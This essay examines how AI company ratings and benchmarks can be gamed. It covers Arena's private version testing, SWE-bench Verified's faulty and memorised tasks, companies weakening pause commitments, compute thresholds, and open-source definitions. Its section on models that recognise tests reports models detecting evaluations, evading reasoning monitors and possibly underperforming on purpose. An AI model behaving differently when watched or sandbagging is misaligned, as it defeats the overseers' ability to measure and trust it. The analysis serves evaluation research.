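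The seven companies that prepared their own reports in 2025 averaged 54, and the other six averaged 25. To see how much of this gap reflects openness rather than effort, Wan and colleagues compared the two groups on six indicators that a company can satisfy only by releasing something publicly, such as model weights or a change log. The companies that prepared reports still scored higher, but only 4.6 points to 3.5, so openness seems to explain only part of the gap.

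Disclosures can also be temporary. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 and named nobody in 2025.

### Avoiding a low rank

Five members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, were in the middle of the 2025 ranking, between fourth and ninth place. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid a particularly low rank but have little incentive to be highly transparent. The scores from earlier editions give this some support:

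| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| Highest minus lowest | 42 | 19 | 15 |

Amazon came last in 2023, gained 29 points within months, and then stopped improving. Meta and OpenAI led in 2023 but later lost their lead. This is roughly what would happen if companies wanted to avoid coming last but didn't much care about coming first.

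But the companies could have ended up in the middle without thinking about their rank. Forum members score worse than other companies on training data and computing, and slightly better on usage policies and other downstream matters. They face similar copyright lawsuits and compete with one another, so they have similar secrets to keep, and they can afford staff to write policies. Wan and colleagues know of no evidence that the Forum coordinates its members' disclosures. Their explanation is plausible, but with only five companies it is hard to distinguish from this simpler one.

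A company can also avoid a low rank by not taking part. Microsoft, the Forum's sixth member, declined in 2025 and received no score. Another company declined, saying it did not consider itself an AI developer. But this works only if the rater is willing to leave the company out, and Stanford considered Anthropic and xAI too important to omit.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute, told Axios that the institute's survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, but this is his impression, and he has a stake in the survey being influential.

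### Publishing the best of many attempts

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, ranks models by popularity. A user enters a prompt, sees answers from two anonymous models and votes for the better one, and a statistical method turns the votes into scores. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model and published only the score of the one they chose. Meta tested 27 versions in the month before it released Llama 4, or 43 including those on Arena's leaderboard for images.

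This raises scores even if the versions are identical. Each measured score includes some luck, and the best of several is likely to be a lucky one. If the versions' measured scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $N$ will exceed the average by about

$$c_N\,\sigma, \qquad c_2 = 0.56,\quad c_{10} = 1.54,\quad c_{20} = 1.87,\quad c_{50} = 2.25$$

The size of the advantage depends on $\sigma$, which Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree about. Singh and colleagues give two different results for their simulation, and Arena replied with its own estimate. The last column shows the spread each figure implies under the formula.

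| Estimate | Versions tested | Advantage | Implied $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues, section summary | 10 | About 100 points | 65 |
| Singh and colleagues, main text | 20 | About 50 points | 27 |
| Arena, after 3,000 votes | 50 | About 11 points | 5 |

Arena objected that Singh and colleagues had chosen their spread arbitrarily. The paper's two results can't both come from the same spread, so the 100-point figure deserves little weight.

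Their experiment on the real leaderboard is more informative. They entered two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model made by Cohere, where several of them worked. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error overlap, so the difference is ordinary noise. But a company can exploit that noise if it is allowed to publish only the higher score. With errors of this size, the best of 27 identical copies would on average score about 22 points too high.

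Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1,097 and 1,059. Chance alone would be unlikely to produce a 38-point gap, so one version probably did suit Arena's voters better. Arena considers this kind of selection a benefit, because a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. That is true if voters' preferences are a good guide to quality, but a company could also select for a chatty style that wins votes without improving the answers much.

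Meta appears to have tuned a version of Llama 4 for Arena, which ranks models by people's votes. That version ranked second, according to the conference abstract of *The Leaderboard Illusion*. Arena said, in a statement quoted in Willison (2025), that Meta should have made clearer that the model was customised for human preference. TechCrunch reported that the downloadable version ranked 32nd when Arena tested it a few days later. New votes on Meta's entry could have removed luck from its score, but they would not have exposed the difference between the two versions.

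Companies can also train on Arena's data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mixture from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, with limited benefits on other tasks. The model's score therefore rose much more than its general ability. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses a fixed set of 500 prompts and an AI judge, so the result may not carry over to votes by people.

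Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a model tested anonymously before release keeps a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on the public version. In its reply to Singh and colleagues, Arena had planned this only for companies that tested more than ten versions at once. A company that shows a model on Arena before its general release must now confirm in writing that the released version is identical. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models, one of the changes Singh and colleagues asked for.

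It did not adopt their two main proposals, which were to publish every score and to limit private versions to about three at a time. Companies can still test several versions, receive the results privately and withdraw a version during testing. The current rules should remove most of the benefit of luck, but companies can still choose the version that voters like best.

### A coding test that wore out

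Scores can also lose their meaning without anyone trying to game them. SWE-bench Verified has 500 problems taken from public software projects, and a model solves one if its change to the code passes hidden tests. OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024 and stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for stopping.

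One is that many tests were faulty. OpenAI had engineers review 138 problems that its o3 model did not solve consistently, and they found serious flaws in about 82 of them (59.4%). In one, the hidden tests required a function name that wasn't in the problem description. If no model could honestly solve those 82, the highest honest score would be about 84%. The record was already 80.9%, only about 13 problems below that.

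The other reason is that some answers were in the models' training data. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three reproduced details of some problems or their solutions. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced one fix when given little more than the problem's ID. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and its written reasoning on one of them included a detail from the software's later release notes. Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 percentage points, as much as the industry's progress over the previous six months.

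There is reason for some suspicion, because OpenAI was itself a rated company and was retiring a test on which a rival, Anthropic, held the record. But OpenAI published its examples, and Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page also labels the benchmark "Flawed".

The same test faults affect composite scores and categorical rules differently. In a composite, a model that has memorized test answers ranks higher than it deserves. Under a rule about dangerous capability, the same model might appear more capable than it is and trigger stricter safeguards, which is the safer mistake. Tests that reject correct solutions understate capability and could keep a dangerous model below the rule's threshold.

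### When the rater changes the measure

Some measures reward the wrong thing from the start. Arena used to score "steerability" by whether a model fixed a mistake right after a user corrected it. A model that made ten mistakes and fixed nine would score 90%, while one that made one mistake and failed to fix it would score zero. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog*, Arena has counted every turn it can judge since September 30, 2026, so a model also gets credit for being right the first time. In October, Arena made a similar change to its measure of how models use the command line, and many models moved in the ranking.

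These changes probably made the scores better. Frequent revisions also make a rating harder to game, because a company can't be sure that this year's easy points will be available next year. Stanford, for example, kept only nine of its 100 indicators unchanged in 2025 and added 55 new ones. But revisions also make scores from different editions harder to compare.

### When a company can rewrite its own rule

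Companies write their own safety frameworks, so a company approaching a threshold can change the threshold or what it requires. Stelling and colleagues found that some companies' commitments had become weaker or less specific over time without a clear justification. Without a log of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders can't easily tell whether a change is a sensible correction or a retreat from a commitment.

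The most important case is the promise to pause unilaterally if models approach danger thresholds. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute concluded in 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided this promise. They said this "moving goalpost" had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. The institute recommended that Anthropic reverse the "walk-back" in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy.

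Anthropic defended the change mainly by arguing that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because the developers with the weakest protections would then set the pace. It also argued that one company might be unable to meet the strictest security requirements alone. Google DeepMind has made the related argument that its safeguards would protect society only if other developers adopted similar ones. The exception for competitors' releases in OpenAI's framework rests on similar reasoning.

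The argument has some force, because a careful lab's pause may achieve little if its customers move to a careless one. But a promise that depends on competitors is weakest in a race, when it matters most. Stelling and colleagues warn that measuring risk relative to competitors could weaken standards across labs. Suppose three labs each promise to be at least as careful as the least careful of the others. If one lowers its standards, the other two can follow without breaking their promises.

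Anthropic and OpenAI have since endorsed the option of slowing or pausing development together, and Google DeepMind's chief executive has expressed support. According to the institute, these proposals require well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on identical and verifiable terms. They don't define what would trigger a pause or who would decide. A categorical rule with so many conditions outside any one company's control may never apply.

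It is hard to say whether Anthropic's revision was a retreat or a correction. It came two weeks after the company acknowledged that it was getting harder to rule out one of its thresholds. A company might act at that moment to avoid an inconvenient rule, or because it had just learned that the rule didn't work. The revision also added regular risk reports. As Axios points out, the institute's panel includes several prominent people who are very worried about advanced AI, so its wording isn't neutral, but there is little doubt that the commitments changed.

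Anthropic's composite score from the institute barely changed, from 2.67 before the revision to 2.66 after it, and the company still had the highest grade for safety frameworks. Improvements elsewhere may have offset the weaker pledge. A rule that required an unconditional commitment to pause would have given Anthropic a different result after the revision.

### Staying below a threshold

A company can also design its product to fall just outside the rule. In 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of powerful AI chips that could exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met that condition, so the company made a version for China, the A800, that exchanged data at 400 gigabytes per second. A year later the government rewrote the rule to cover the A800.

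There is no public evidence that any developer has kept a model below the EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations, or California's threshold of $10^{26}$, to avoid the duties that apply above it. Doing so would make little sense for the leading labs, because they would have to give up much of the computing power that makes their models competitive. A smaller developer has more reason to do it if its planned model would slightly exceed a threshold.

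The absence of evidence that developers avoid compute thresholds doesn't mean much. The obvious sign would be a cluster of models just below a threshold, but outsiders can't look for one without reliable figures. In the 2025 transparency index, only IBM and Writer disclosed the computing power used in their final training runs. Wan and colleagues found that the developers of models thought to have used the most computing power were the least open. Google said exact figures could reveal trade secrets.

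Companies have a similar incentive to keep a model's capability level low, but this incentive doesn't always decide the level. OpenAI classed GPT-6 Astra as Critical and, according to its *Safety overview* (2026), strengthened the model's protections as a result, though it still released the model.

### Models that recognise tests

Models can also respond to ratings without any decision by the company. Training rewards a model for doing well on graded tasks, and a capable model may learn to detect when someone is grading it. OpenAI calls it "verbalized metagaming" when a model's written reasoning discusses how it will be graded or rewarded.

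OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on hard hacking problems and left a second, forbidden way to get the answer in the surrounding test software. GPT-5.6 Sol had used it in most runs. Astra never tried it, but its reasoning mentioned grading in about half of the runs. The test therefore doesn't show whether Astra had become more trustworthy or had recognised an obvious trap. OpenAI later added to the system card that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings".

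The problem seems to be growing. The system card for the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, reports more signs that the model detected when it was being evaluated, according to extracts the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz published in November 2026. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that check its reasoning.

Test recognition can distort both forms of rating. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary runs but in only 1% of the runs it recognises as tests. If it recognises a share $r$ of the tests, its measured rate is

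$$10\% \times (1-r) + 1\% \times r$$

| Share of tests recognised | Measured rate of misbehaviour | Ranks ahead of a model that always misbehaves in 5% of runs? | Passes a 2% limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | No | No |
| 50% | 5.5% | No | No |
| 60% | 4.6% | Yes | No |
| 90% | 1.9% | Yes | Yes |

Under a composite score, the model outranks a better-behaved one once it recognises about 56% of the tests. A strict threshold also fails, though only once the model recognises more of them, and a pass may then be more misleading than a high composite score because it suggests that the model is safe to use. Changing the weights or making the formula stricter would not help, because the error is in the measurements. On tests of dangerous capabilities, a model might deliberately do badly to stay below a threshold.

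Raters can compare a model's behaviour in runs where it mentions being tested with its behaviour in other runs. This misses cases where the model recognises a test but doesn't mention it in its written reasoning, and a company that trains its model not to mention tests could hide the problem. Raters can also measure real use. In October 2026 Arena launched an Alignment Index that looks for unauthorised actions and deceptive claims of success in people's sessions with AI agents. A model has less reason to change its behaviour in these sessions, but dangerous situations may hardly ever come up.

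### Pressure on the rater

The World Bank's *Doing Business* index is one of the best-documented cases of how those being rated respond. From 2003, the Bank scored countries on how easy their regulations made it to run a business and combined the results into a ranking that eventually covered 190 economies. Governments took the ranking seriously. India, for example, aimed to reach the top 50 and rose from 142nd to 63rd in five years. Many of its reforms were real, but in India the index covered only Delhi and Mumbai, so the government could improve its rank without changing much for businesses elsewhere.

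Others tried to influence the index itself. In 2020 the Bank found irregularities in its data, and its board hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate. The firm reported in September 2021 that China would have fallen to 85th place in the 2018 edition if staff had not changed its data. It found that they did so after pressure from aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and from its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva. Chinese officials had repeatedly complained about their ranking, and the Bank was seeking China's support for a capital increase. The changes raised China's score by less than a point out of 100, but scores in the middle of the table were so close that this kept China in 78th place.

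The investigators also found improper changes in the 2020 edition that made Saudi Arabia, rather than Jordan, the most improved country. Saudi Arabia was an important client that paid the Bank for advice. Georgieva rejected the findings about China, and the board of the International Monetary Fund, which she led by then, kept its confidence in her. The Bank discontinued the index on the day it published the investigators' report.

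The staff changed the index's data before anyone applied the formula, so its public methods, fixed indicators and simple weights didn't protect it. A published pass mark would have been just as vulnerable, and a country slightly below it would have had a strong reason to ask for a small correction.

No inquiry has found anything similar in a rating of AI labs, but some raters have comparable ties to the companies they rate. SaferAI advised G42 on the framework it later scored. The Stanford centre behind the transparency index discloses partnerships with Google and IBM and states that they did not affect the scores. Arena's changelog addresses "our customers" as well as its community. At the World Bank, the pressure came through senior managers who had other business with the countries concerned, so a rater's independence depends partly on whether its scorers report to the people who manage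 such relationships.

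## What readers can check and dispute

Outsiders can catch mistakes or favouritism in a rating only if they can see how the rater reached it. They may object to five things, and each objection depends on the rater having published different information.

| What someone disputes | Example | What the rater must publish |
|---|---|---|
| A fact | The company did publish the policy that the rater couldn't find | The evidence, with sources and dates |
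| The reading of a fact | The rater treated a firm commitment as a vague one | The exact passage, the criterion and the reason for the score |
| A weight or threshold | Security should count for more, or the minimum should be 60 | The number, the reason for it and the scores it applies to |
| The choice of indicators | The rating ignores how the company treats whistleblowers | The full list of indicators, with definitions |
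| How the results combine | One very bad area should sink the whole grade | The formula and every component score, before rounding |

If a rater accepts an objection to a fact about one company, or to how it was interpreted, the rater has to change only that company's result. Accepting an objection to a weight, an indicator or the formula can change every company's result, so a company that wants a better score will probably get further by arguing about facts.

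### Are rules easier to contest?

The usual argument for rules is that they show which condition decided the verdict. If a rater required all nine of METR's common elements, Amazon would know that it only had to argue about its conditions for halting development. By contrast, OpenAI missed a C+ in the AI Safety Index by 0.02, which it could have lost on any of 37 indicators.

This advantage shrinks when a company fails several conditions. Cohere lacks five of the nine elements, so it would have to win five arguments to pass. If it had an independent 50% chance of winning each one, it would win all five only about 3% of the time. It would probably win two or three, and each win would raise its score under a composite that counted the elements.

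The wording of a rule matters more. Stelling and colleagues report that xAI's draft safety framework contained specific capability thresholds, which Grok 4 exceeded on cybersecurity tests. The final version, published in August 2025, removed those thresholds, so a critic can no longer cite one that Grok 4 exceeded and ask what xAI will do about it.

Most of the 12 frameworks studied use phrases such as "as appropriate" for major steps like pausing development, and don't make clear who has the final decision. A company can always answer that it didn't consider a pause appropriate. Such a rule is as hard to dispute as an unpublished weight in a composite score. A published weight is easier to dispute, because anyone who disagrees with it can change it and recalculate the score. Rules are therefore easier to dispute than composite scores only when their conditions are precise and the evidence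 for each condition is public.

### What three raters publish

| Can an outsider dispute... | SaferAI | Future of Life Institute | Artificial Analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| a fact? | Yes | Yes | Partly, as some tests are private |
| its reading? | Yes | Only in general terms | Partly |
| a weight? | Yes | Between domains, but not within them | Yes |
| the choice of indicators? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
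| how the results combine? | Yes | Approximately, from rounded grades | Yes |

SaferAI is the most open of the three, since readers can see its weights as well as the quotations and reasoning behind each score. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that the boundary between a 25% and a 50% score isn't always sharp, and they want readers to be able to "reach different conclusions".

One of SaferAI's criteria, for example, is whether a company explains why it excludes certain risks. Cohere's framework excludes radiological, nuclear and autonomy risks on the grounds that studies of their likelihood are methodologically immature. SaferAI still gave it no more than 10% on this criterion. A reader could reasonably think that an explicit reason deserves 50%, even if the reason is weak. For a criterion of average weight, that would add about 0.6 points to Cohere's total of 8%, and Cohere would still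 come last.

The explanations run to more than 100,000 words, so few people will check much of them. Publishing them also can't settle every objection. SaferAI checks whether a framework contains a commitment, not whether the commitment is good, so a company can score well for defining thresholds that are too high to catch a dangerous model. Judging the quality of a commitment would take internal documents that outsiders don't have.

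The Future of Life Institute publishes the evidence it gives its reviewers and the companies' survey answers, but not individual reviewers' grades. A company can therefore show that an evidence sheet is wrong, but it can't work out how much the mistake lowered its grade, because each reviewer weighs the indicators differently. The institute also publishes some criticism from its own panel. One reviewer described the "Current Harms" domain as "not a fully representative assessment of current harm", and the institute agreed that its benchmarks miss harms such as AI-associated psychosis and environmental costs.

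Artificial Analysis publishes its weights and formulas, the models it uses as graders and many of the instructions it gives them. In AA-Briefcase, the AI grader can't open the files that a submission cites, and it is instructed to judge citations by whether they are present, specific and well formed. A model could therefore pass this check with an invented but plausible citation. Because the instructions are public, readers can dispute whether this is a serious flaw or an acceptable shortcut.

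The tasks in AutomationBench-AA are private, which makes them harder for companies to train on but also hides any faults. OpenAI's engineers could find the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified only because they could read the problems. If a private test had as many faults, the companies that lost points because of them wouldn't know. A rater could reduce this problem by letting independent reviewers inspect the private tasks and publish how many they found faulty. Artificial Analysis provides a more limited remedy for AA-Briefcase by publishing a set of example tasks.

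### What a score of 37% means

AI Lab Watch was the work of one person, Zach Stein-Perlman. Stein-Perlman (2025) announced a rewritten version in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* and admitted, "I don't feel great about the numbers". Stein-Perlman saw the scorecard mostly as a collection of information.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who worked at Anthropic, asked why the site then had so many numbers. Stein-Perlman replied that they were "much better than nothing" and conveyed a lot of real information, which more cautious alternatives would not. A commenter who had helped design the site added that numbers show readers where to look in what would otherwise be a huge amount of prose.

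Another reader, Anders Lindström, thought it was silly to give a score based on guesswork. When others disagreed, Lindström asked what a score of 100%, 50% or 37% would mean, and nobody had answered three months later.

In July 2025, AI Lab Watch gave OpenAI 37% for "boosting safety research". This was the share of the available points that Stein-Perlman thought OpenAI had earned on a list of weighted criteria. It didn't mean that OpenAI had done 37% of what safety requires. The weights reflected both how important a criterion was for safety and how informative the available evidence was. Something vital but hard to measure could therefore get a low weight, so even 100% wouldn't have meant that a company was safe.

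Other scores have clearer units. In Stanford's index, a score of 37 means a company made 37 of the 100 listed disclosures. The forum post *AI benchmarking has a y axis problem* points to measures that estimate real-world quantities, such as the length of tasks a model can complete, but nobody has a comparable unit for a lab's safety.

Lindström was right that the percentages had little meaning on their own. But they did allow comparisons, and the published weights made those comparisons easy to check. Meta's total of 5% came from three of the seven categories:

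$$0.27 \times 1 + 0.21 \times 2 + 0.14 \times 28 = 4.6$$

Almost all of it came from the last term, safety research. Someone who thinks published research is weak evidence of how a company handles its own models could leave that category out, and xAI would then rank above Meta. The same calculation reproduces the totals of five of the other six companies, and DeepSeek's to within a point. Readers would find it much harder to test a page of prose this way.

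AI Lab Watch also stated that its author endorsed "the words more than the numbers" and that the scores and weights were largely judgement calls. Stein-Perlman stopped maintaining the site in September 2025, so readers can still recalculate the old scores, but no one corrects factual errors any more. This also affects the AI Safety Index because it uses the site's list of safety research, although the Future of Life Institute adds newer work.

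### Stanford's right of reply

Stanford's team lets companies object before it publishes their scores. In 2025, Wan and colleagues sent all 13 companies their draft scores with a justification for each indicator, even if the company hadn't submitted a report. Companies had a week to give a first response, and many then exchanged long emails or arranged meetings. On average, they clarified, corrected or updated their disclosures on 18.9 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.71 points, almost a quarter of the final average. AI21 Labs gained the most, going from 47 to 66.

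Some of these changes corrected errors, since a company knows best where it has published something. A company could also earn a point by disclosing something new, so the 9.71 points don't measure how often the draft scores were wrong.

A transparency index can reasonably reward new disclosures, because the public learns more from them. But the process also favors companies whose staff have time to reply. One company declined to take part because its team was too busy to prepare a report. This would be a more serious problem in a rating of safety practices, since a good reply to a rater doesn't make a model safer.

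Replies also tend to correct only the errors that lower a company's score. Suppose the raters wrongly deny a company five points and wrongly award it five others, so its draft total is correct. The company will point out the first mistake but has no reason to mention the second, and its final score will be five points too high. Publishing both the draft and final scores, with the reason for each change, would help outsiders look for undeserved points.

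*Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) criticised Stanford's index for not opening individual data points to scrutiny, although companies could already rebut their scores in the index's first edition. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse's own index of open AI models links every judgement to public evidence and accepts contributions from anyone.

### The dispute over open-source AI

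The Open Source AI Definition is a categorical rule that people have disputed at every level, from individual facts to whether a yes-or-no rule makes sense. The Open Source Initiative (OSI), a non-profit that has defined open-source software for almost three decades, released version 1.0 in October 2024. The label is valuable partly for marketing and partly because the EU AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties.

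To qualify under the OSI definition, a developer has to release a model's weights and code on terms that let anyone use, study, modify and share the system. The developer doesn't have to release all the training data (BigDATAwire, *OSI Open AI Definition Stops Short of Requiring Open Data*, 2024), but it has to provide the data it can legally share and enough information about the rest for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

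The Open Source Initiative's *The Open Source AI Definition 1.0* defends this compromise by arguing that requiring developers to release everything would limit open-source AI to the few systems trained only on open data. An article on All Things Open adds that EU law lets developers train on some copyrighted material but not redistribute it, and that requiring the release of all data would exclude any system built on private medical records.

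Critics objected while OSI was still drafting the definition, in a forum thread called *Open Source AI needs to require data to be viable*. Mark Dingemanse pointed out that Mistral could release a model's weights under a permissive licence and get the benefits of the label while revealing nothing about how it made the model. Weights are also the hardest part of a model to interpret. With the training data, researchers can audit what went into a model and, for example, find test questions that inflate its benchmark scores.

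Liesenfeld and Dingemanse went further and objected to yes-or-no rules themselves. They judged 40 text generators on 14 aspects of openness, giving one point for open, half a point for partial and none for closed. A single verdict can hide differences between models. The makers of BloomZ released its training code and documented its data in detail, but its licence forbids certain harmful uses. Meta released the weights of Llama 2 to people who filled in a form, and disclosed little about how it was trained. Both models fail OSI's rule, but BloomZ ranks near the top of the graded scale and Llama 2 ranks far lower.

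They also argued that a licence-based definition gives corporate lobbyists a "single pressure point". If a company can weaken one condition, it gets the whole label. Spreading the assessment over 14 aspects should make this harder.

Stefano Maffulli, then OSI's executive director, replied that grading plays "into the hands of the open washers", companies that call a mostly closed model open. Maffulli considers open source binary because users either control the technology or they don't, and would group every model that narrowly falls short with the other failures under "a big FAIL stamp". The lawyer Pamela Chestek added that more degrees of openness would give companies more room for deceptive claims.

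The formula supports part of this objection. With equal weights, a model could score 12 out of 14 while its developer kept both kinds of training data secret, if it got full marks on every other aspect. Liesenfeld and Dingemanse also expect companies to lobby for more weight on whatever is easiest to open, so a graded score spreads the pressure without removing it.

But OSI's verdict also depends on a judgment of degree, because someone has to decide whether the information about the data is detailed enough. A critic in the same thread quoted Maffulli as describing the draft as "vague on purpose" so that it would survive changes in technology. Maffulli also didn't expect anyone to rebuild a system to check that the information was sufficient. If nobody runs that test, whether a system meets the condition depends on the opinion of whoever reads the documentation.

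Even so, the rule made some arguments easy to settle, because participants could name the condition they were arguing about. One argued that OLMo, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, should fail because the licence for its training data restricted use. Another pointed out that the institute had just changed the licence, and a supporter of requiring open data then accepted that OLMo would qualify. Someone else objected that the institute hadn't checked the rights to everything in the dataset.

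Readers could challenge the graded index in the same way. Maffulli questioned its top mark for the data behind one Pythia chat model because the developers shared some of that data through links that could stop working. Dingemanse conceded that the survey covered data availability only superficially.

Pythia's developers trained it on the Pile, a public dataset that its hosts later took down after a copyright complaint. Under a strict rule requiring open data, Pythia could have passed at first and failed later, even though the model had not changed.

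Maffulli suggested adding a column to the index showing whether each system meets OSI's definition. Dingemanse agreed that this would be easy and that legislators and regulators probably need a clear verdict. But researchers and teachers can use a very open model even if its licence is restrictive, so they also need the details.

Both forms of rating are still in use. The European Open Source AI Index now applies the graded approach, while Open Source Initiative's *Open Weights Are Good. Open Source Is Better* (2026) treats open weights and open source as separate categories. OSI still listed version 1.0 as its definition in December 2026, but it has started to discuss the definition's future. Open Source Initiative's *Open Source AI Salons* (2026) reports on the first of a series of meetings on the subject.

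Many users seem less concerned about the label. *Open AI in the Wild* (2026), a study of an online forum for people who run models themselves, found that members judge openness mainly by how useful a developer's releases are in practice, especially the weights. A model that fails OSI's definition can still be open enough for them.
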